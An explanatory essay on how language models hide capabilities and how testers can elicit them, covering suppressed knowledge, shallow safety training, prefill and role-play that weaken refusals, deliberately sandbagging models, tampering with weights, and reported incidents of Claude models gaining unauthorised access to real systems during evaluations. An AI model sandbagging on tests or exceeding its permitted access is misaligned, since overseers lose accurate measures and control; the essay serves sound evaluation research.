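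Marks and colleagues also cite a comparison of base and chat models in which fewer than 1% of the internal features were specific to the chat model. These features often concerned refusals and responses to false information. This is consistent with post-training adding a relatively small mechanism for withholding answers and leaving most of the model's knowledge in place, although a small share of features could still have large effects.

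Leaving the chat format doesn't always get past the training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again without the chat format, it changed the subject every time. In another test, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide whether the model got a harmless probability problem (heads) or a request for help with mass poisoning (tails), and the model had to continue that message with the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" only 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference on average over many versions of the test. Some trained behaviour therefore affects text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

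If disrupted suppression is the mechanism, an irrelevant change of context can work as well as a relevant one. The best evidence for this is the effect of unrelated chat on Casademunt and colleagues' censored models. But when Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the facts about a character's life with neutral facts of the same length, the small shift towards the character's beliefs did not appear. This difference makes sense if unrelated text can interrupt a trained habit but can't give the model a character to imitate.

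The explanation also predicts that developers can prevent the effect by training the suppression in many different contexts, as the red team did with the sandbagging model Cedar.

It is harder to tell whether suppression is separate from persona selection. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob isn't lying, so a test for dishonesty could miss the switch. If the model does switch, a prompt that kept it playing Alice would restore the knowledge by both selecting a persona and disrupting suppression.

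Prefill can work in a similar way. Once a reply begins with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the most consistent continuation is to help. The prefill prevents a refusal from starting, and it also gives the model evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking.

Researchers can sometimes find parts of a model that work against a correct answer, such as the attention heads that Niyigaba and colleagues switched off in models told to underperform. But such parts also exist in models that nobody has trained or told to fail. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models, all ordinary base models, and found heads that suppressed the right answer in few-shot tasks. Removing them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Some of the same heads supported correct answers in a different task. Finding such heads therefore doesn't show that a model is sandbagging.

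### Matching explanations to cases

No single explanation covers all the results, and some fit particular cases much better than others.

| What happened | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher role helped GPT-3.5 with coin-flip puzzles | Extra computation | Asking for steps without a role helped even more |
| Examples helped base models with short, familiar tasks | Inference from context | A function vector can replace the examples and adds no text |
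| A professional role produced a more detailed answer | Persona selection | The role supplied none of the added facts, and the gain was not just a matter of length |
| Examples made censored models more truthful | Disrupted suppression | Unrelated chat also helped |
| Examples had opposite effects on models told to fail | Inference from context | The prompt contained conflicting evidence about what to do |

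The last row is the least certain. Qwen3 and Mistral may have given different weights to the examples and the instruction to fail, but that description would fit almost any pair of results unless someone measured the weights beforehand, as Bigelow and colleagues did for characters.

Copying out the full game record may improve a model's chess for at least two reasons. An unbroken record is good evidence that a sensible move comes next, and copying it gives the model more tokens in which to work out the position. To separate these explanations, a researcher could extract a function vector from prompts that contain a full game record and insert it while the model plays in ordinary conversation. If the model then made fewer illegal moves without writing anything extra, the record must have helped at least partly by indicating what kind of text to produce. If nothing changed, the result would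 be harder to interpret, because a vector that is enough to produce antonyms may be too simple to help with chess.

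## What follows for safety training and for capability tests?

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to refuse some requests and test it for dangerous abilities. Hidden capabilities could undermine both, by an argument that runs as follows:

1. Training shapes what a model does in the situations that the training covers.
2. If an ability doesn't show in those situations, the model may lack it, but training may also have suppressed it, or nobody may have set a task that called for it.
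3. In another situation, such as a role or a run of worked examples, the ability can appear.
4. So good default behaviour does not show that the ability is absent.

Changing a model's situation can clearly bring out an ability, as it did with ChatGPT's chess, which most people had overlooked, and with the facts that developers had suppressed in censored Chinese models. Failing to find an ability therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks it, but it can still be very unlikely that the model has it. How worried a developer should be depends on how far safety training generalizes beyond its examples, and on how likely a test is to bring out an ability that the model has.

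### How deep does safety training go?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared small chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models behind them. They took harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each position k in the answer:

D(k) = Σ P_chat(t) · ln(P_chat(t) / P_base(t))

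The sum runs over every possible next token t, and each probability is conditional on the request and the answer so far. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

Suppose the chat model begins with a refusing word 98% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. If we only distinguish refusing words from all others, D is about 2.16. If the probabilities of a refusing word at the twentieth token are 12% and 10%, D is only 0.002. In both pairs of models, Qi and colleagues found large differences in the first few tokens and much smaller ones later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. Lin and colleagues had similarly found that a chat model mostly wrote what its base model would have predicted.

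A second experiment shows that a model has to learn very little to look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had no safety training, but in ordinary text an apology like this is seldom followed by what was just refused.

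Qi and colleagues explain why training might stop there. People who write example answers for training have no reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would have written after a different opening. Both kinds of training therefore leave what comes after the opening mostly unchanged.

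So a refusal from one of these models is poor evidence that it couldn't have answered. Role-play and prompts with many examples have also weakened refusals in chat models.

The shallowness is avoidable. When Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, the models became more robust to several common attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the request before making an explicit decision. The effect of training is then spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

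*ShallowDefend* still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 and 2024. Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 steered away from a dangerous text even outside the chat format, and the sandbagging model Cedar resisted prompts on tests that its training had not included. Varied training can therefore work well beyond the situations it covers, though a developer has to test how far.

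Persona selection gives another reason to expect gaps between a model's test scores and its abilities, because a model that has learnt to play a cautious assistant may still be able to play someone else. A weak answer that looks like an honest attempt is more misleading than a refusal, because a tester can easily spot a refusal and know that the score doesn't measure ability.

### What a failed test is worth

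Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change a tester's mind. Let h be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d the probability that the test would bring it out if it were there. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure

P(has the ability) = h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

If h is 50% and the test would reveal the ability, when present, 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 9%. If that rate is only 10%, a failure lowers it only to 47%.

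More prompts help only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and that each of ten prompts would have a 30% chance of revealing it. If the prompts are independent, ten failures lower the probability that the model has the ability to under 3%. But if the model has learnt to fail on anything that looks like an exam, and all ten prompts look like exams, they may provide little more evidence than one prompt, which leaves the probability at about 41%. A tester with time for ten attempts should therefore use a mixture of roles, examples, tools and training rather than ten wordings of the same request.

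The value of d also depends on the ability. Developers want their models to be good at programming, so a chat model that fails a programming test in a sensible set-up probably can't do the task. They don't want models to help with biological weapons, so a failure on a test of that ability may reflect the model's training more than its knowledge. This difference explains much of the dispute over which version of a model to test.

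### Should testers also test the base model?

Some safety researchers have objected to developers running capability tests on chat models instead of the base models they came from. They draw an analogy with a hypothetical chess AI whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight and punish it whenever it beats them. After enough training it always loses, but to lose narrowly to a strong player, it has to play well and judge the position accurately. The training could therefore have made it better at chess, even though anyone who goes by its record will think it weaker than its trainers.

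On this view, testing the base model as well is a sensible precaution, because it has not yet been trained to hide anything. Base models may also do better at tasks that appear in the training text in a particular form, such as game records.

Their critics reply that the analogy doesn't fit the abilities that matter most. Developers train models to write software and carry out long tasks, which in the analogy means rewarding the chess AI for winning. Base models are bad at long, open-ended work even with plenty of prompting. The base version of GPT-4 reportedly did poorly when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried it as an agent. Testing the base model could therefore give a developer false reassurance. The critics accept that a chat model may refuse or make little effort in areas like weapons and cybercrime, but they expect a small amount of fine-tuning to fix that.

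The person who proposed the analogy conceded that developers don't currently train models to do anything like "put up a good fight but lose", and claimed only that such training could strengthen an ability while concealing it. Testing the base model wouldn't solve this problem, because the ability might not have existed before the training.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, provide some relevant measurements. They ranked 61 base and chat models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They did this once with the models as they were, and again after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. On one question-answering benchmark, these were the ranks of two base models and their chat versions:

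| Model | Rank as released | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 24 | 4 |

Testing only the released chat models would have greatly underestimated their capabilities, which supports the case for looking at the base model. But after fine-tuning, the results were nearly the same whichever version the researchers had started from, as the critics predicted.

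The benchmarks also came to agree with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of pairs to agreeing on about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between ordinary rankings seems to come from how well each model happens to be prepared for each test.

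However, the fine-tuning used up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, which is enough to teach a model new things, so Zhang and colleagues say that they measure a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. Some of the improvement will come from hidden capability, but their design doesn't show how much. The benchmarks are also mostly multiple choice, so we can't tell from them whether base models are worse at long tasks.

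### Abilities that nobody thought to test

Another reason to examine base models is that they may have abilities that no standard test covers. The best-known examples are reports of the base version of GPT-4 identifying authors from their prose. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, set up a simulated conversation to get help with his writing, but the AI character kept saying that the text was by Drexler. In another report, a fairly well-known Haskell programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds of continuation, it produced a link, with her name in it, to the repository where she kept her drafts.

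If a model can reliably identify an author from two paragraphs of text, it could connect an anonymous account with its owner, which would be useful for fraud. A chat model might not show this ability because developers train chat models not to make things up, and naming an author from so little text looks a lot like doing that. GPT-4's chat version often declined to answer questions that it treated as too speculative, even when it seemed to have the answer.

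Still, these are anecdotes, and nobody counted the times the model named the wrong person. Drexler has written a great deal on unusual subjects, so the model may have identified him more by topic than by style. A better test would use unpublished passages by about 100 authors on the same few subjects. If the base model picked the right author from the full list far more than 1% of the time, and the chat version didn't, post-training would have hidden a real ability. If a chat model did as well as the base model when told that guessing was fine, the base model wouldn't be needed to reveal that ability.

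The stories are a better argument for exploring models without a fixed set of tasks than for base models in particular. A benchmark measures an ability that somebody has already thought of. Long, open-ended use sometimes reveals other abilities, as it did with the grandmaster prompt, and testers can then design controlled tests for them.

The critics are more convincing about abilities that developers deliberately train, which are best tested in a well-prompted or fine-tuned chat model. Base models are worth testing when an ability comes mostly from pretraining and post-training either doesn't target it or works against it.

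### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

The critics propose testing a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to do every task as well as it can without refusing. This model keeps the benefits of post-training, such as following instructions and using tools, so it should usually score higher on a dangerous task than either the base model or the released one.

Developers do something similar, at least in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards that released models have. Those safeguards may not be the same as refusal training, so this doesn't show that every developer tests a helpful-only model, or that any developer does so for every kind of danger.

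The same document describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during such evaluations. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and later found a fourth, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The incidents show that a test of a less restricted model needs better isolation than these evaluations had, though they don't show whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the harm. The proponent of base-model tests had also worried that training a helpful-only model at all might be risky.

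Removing refusals removes only one of the things that can hide an ability. A helpful-only model can still misread an odd format, or lose track of a long task because it has nowhere to keep notes.

### Safety judgements that rest on capability estimates

Developers now rely on capability estimates when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

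METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the models could do much more than the tests suggested, that judgement would lose its main support. The review was also fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

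A year earlier, METR had also relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 when it agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk was low. Models have improved a great deal since then, and it has become harder to show that they can't do something.

Capability tests can become too easy for the models they measure. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a February 2026 report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The model already did so well on most of the autonomy tests that they could no longer set a limit on its ability. Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

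In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. It couldn't get one because Mythos 5 succeeded too often, including on some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic.

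METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) was based on access to much more of Anthropic's private data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even well-informed reviewers can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

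Outsiders can't easily check such judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

A better role or a few worked examples alone would probably not have changed any of these conclusions. Expert roles rarely raise accuracy in recent models, and examples made no clear difference to GPT-5 on a difficult forecasting task. Developers also put a lot of effort into training models for software and research. The bigger dangers for these estimates are tests that are too easy, set-ups that handicap the model, and models that underperform on purpose. A clever prompt may help to reveal deliberate underperformance, but only if the model has not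 learnt to resist it.

### What a careful test involves

The AI Security Institute wrote a checklist based on its experience of elicitation. Before the main experiment, testers choose a baseline, decide how to analyse the results and run a small pilot. A 20-point gain from a new prompt means little if the default prompt was a bad one. The checklist also covers data leakage, in which information about the test questions gets into the material used to develop the method, and differences between the development questions and the final test questions.

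The next steps depend more on the testers' skill. Testers look for gross failures, such as a model that never manages to call a tool, and fix them before drawing any conclusion from the score. They make sure the model can use the tools it needs, and keep trying prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. The institute treats some of this advice as provisional because methods often don't carry over from one model or task to another.

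Researchers there report methods that failed as well as ones that worked. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures and makes the successes easier to interpret. If someone reports only the best of thirty methods, readers will overestimate its result.

How hard a tester should try to elicit a capability depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. An amateur with a chat window and a well-funded group with its own programmers won't get the same performance out of a model, and the institute uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different attackers could achieve. A plain prompt might be the right test for the amateur, but the tester should use every available method when estimating what the well-funded group could do.

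Testing a model with more prompts still gives only a lower bound on its capabilities. In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues make this point about all tests that only vary the input. They propose also changing the model's weights or internal activity, which they call tampering.

"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" compared five ways of attacking a model through its input with six kinds of tampering, on models that other researchers had treated to remove harmful abilities. The success of tampering predicted the success of new input attacks, which usually did no better than the tampering. A small amount of further training also reversed the effects of the leading unlearning methods. Tampering is therefore a useful check for developers, because a prompt is less likely to bring out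 an ability that even fine-tuning can't. It is also the realistic test for open models, since anyone who downloads one can change its weights.

Fine-tuning on one good demonstration also finally unlocked the sandbagging model Cedar. A model's score after fine-tuning is a better estimate of its limit than its score from prompting, but it is still not an upper bound. Five examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning on some password-locked models, and GPT-3.5's chess performance depended on the format even after training.

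Testers can roughly estimate the remaining error by practising on models whose hidden abilities they know. Suppose a method usually recovers 80% of the gap between a locked model's displayed and true scores. If it raises a new model's score from 30% to 50%, the tester might guess that the true figure is about 55%. This assumes that the new model hides its abilities in the same way as the practice models, which is doubtful if it underperforms for reasons of its own. It is safer to leave a margin by treating a score just below a danger threshold as if it had crossed it.

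### The same model in two set-ups

A large gap between set-ups can remain even in the strongest models. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore small, unfamiliar games and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. It did so in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% in the standard one.

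ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, explains the difference using the previous version of the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. These are the scores for GPT-6 Astra, in per cent:

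| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In the standard set-up, the model's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it solved nearly everything at every reasoning setting. The run at maximum effort also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard set-up.

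GPT-6.2 Astra's gain from preserved reasoning is better evidence of hidden capability than Claude Opus 4.6's gain from a hand-crafted harness. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, so the solutions must have come from the model. The standard score is useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, but it underestimates what GPT-6.2 Astra can do by about 30 points. The true gap could be larger, because the benchmark stops at 100%.

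This case involved no role or example. For a model that works through hundreds of steps, being able to keep its own reasoning can matter far more than the wording of the request.

### The best of twenty prompts

Set-ups and bad prompts lead testers to underestimate a model, but choosing the best of many prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every one of them. The scores will still differ by luck. The standard deviation of each score is

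√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score about

50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

The tester would measure a 9-point gain from a prompt that has no real effect. There is a 60% chance that at least one of the 20 prompts produces 59 or more correct answers.

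The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts and questions, when every prompt's true accuracy is 50%:

| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 400 questions | 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.9% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% | 52.5% |

Adding questions reduces false gain much more than cutting prompts does. With 100 questions, cutting the prompts from 100 to 20 removes only about 3 points of false gain, while increasing the questions to 400 halves the false gain.

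These figures assume that the prompts succeed and fail independently, which makes them something of a worst case. In practice, a model tends to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong whichever prompt is used. If it always answered the same 50 questions correctly, every prompt would score 50% and there would be no false gain. Most cases lie in between, and a tester can run the default prompt several times to see how much the score varies.

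The remedy is to test the winning prompt on fresh questions. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, so in the example above its expected score returns to 50%. But with 100 fresh questions, the margin of error is still about 10 points either way, too wide to confirm a small gain. If the tester adjusts the prompt after seeing the new score, the second set of questions has become part of the selection, and another fresh set is needed.

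Sometimes, though, the best of many attempts is the right thing to measure. If a user can check the result, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, then one success in 20 is a success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. An attacker who can check results cheaply will have that advantage too, so a test for dangerous abilities should allow for it. On a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, the user has no way of telling which of 20 answers is the right one, and a score that picks out the correct answers afterwards describes something that nobody could do in practice.
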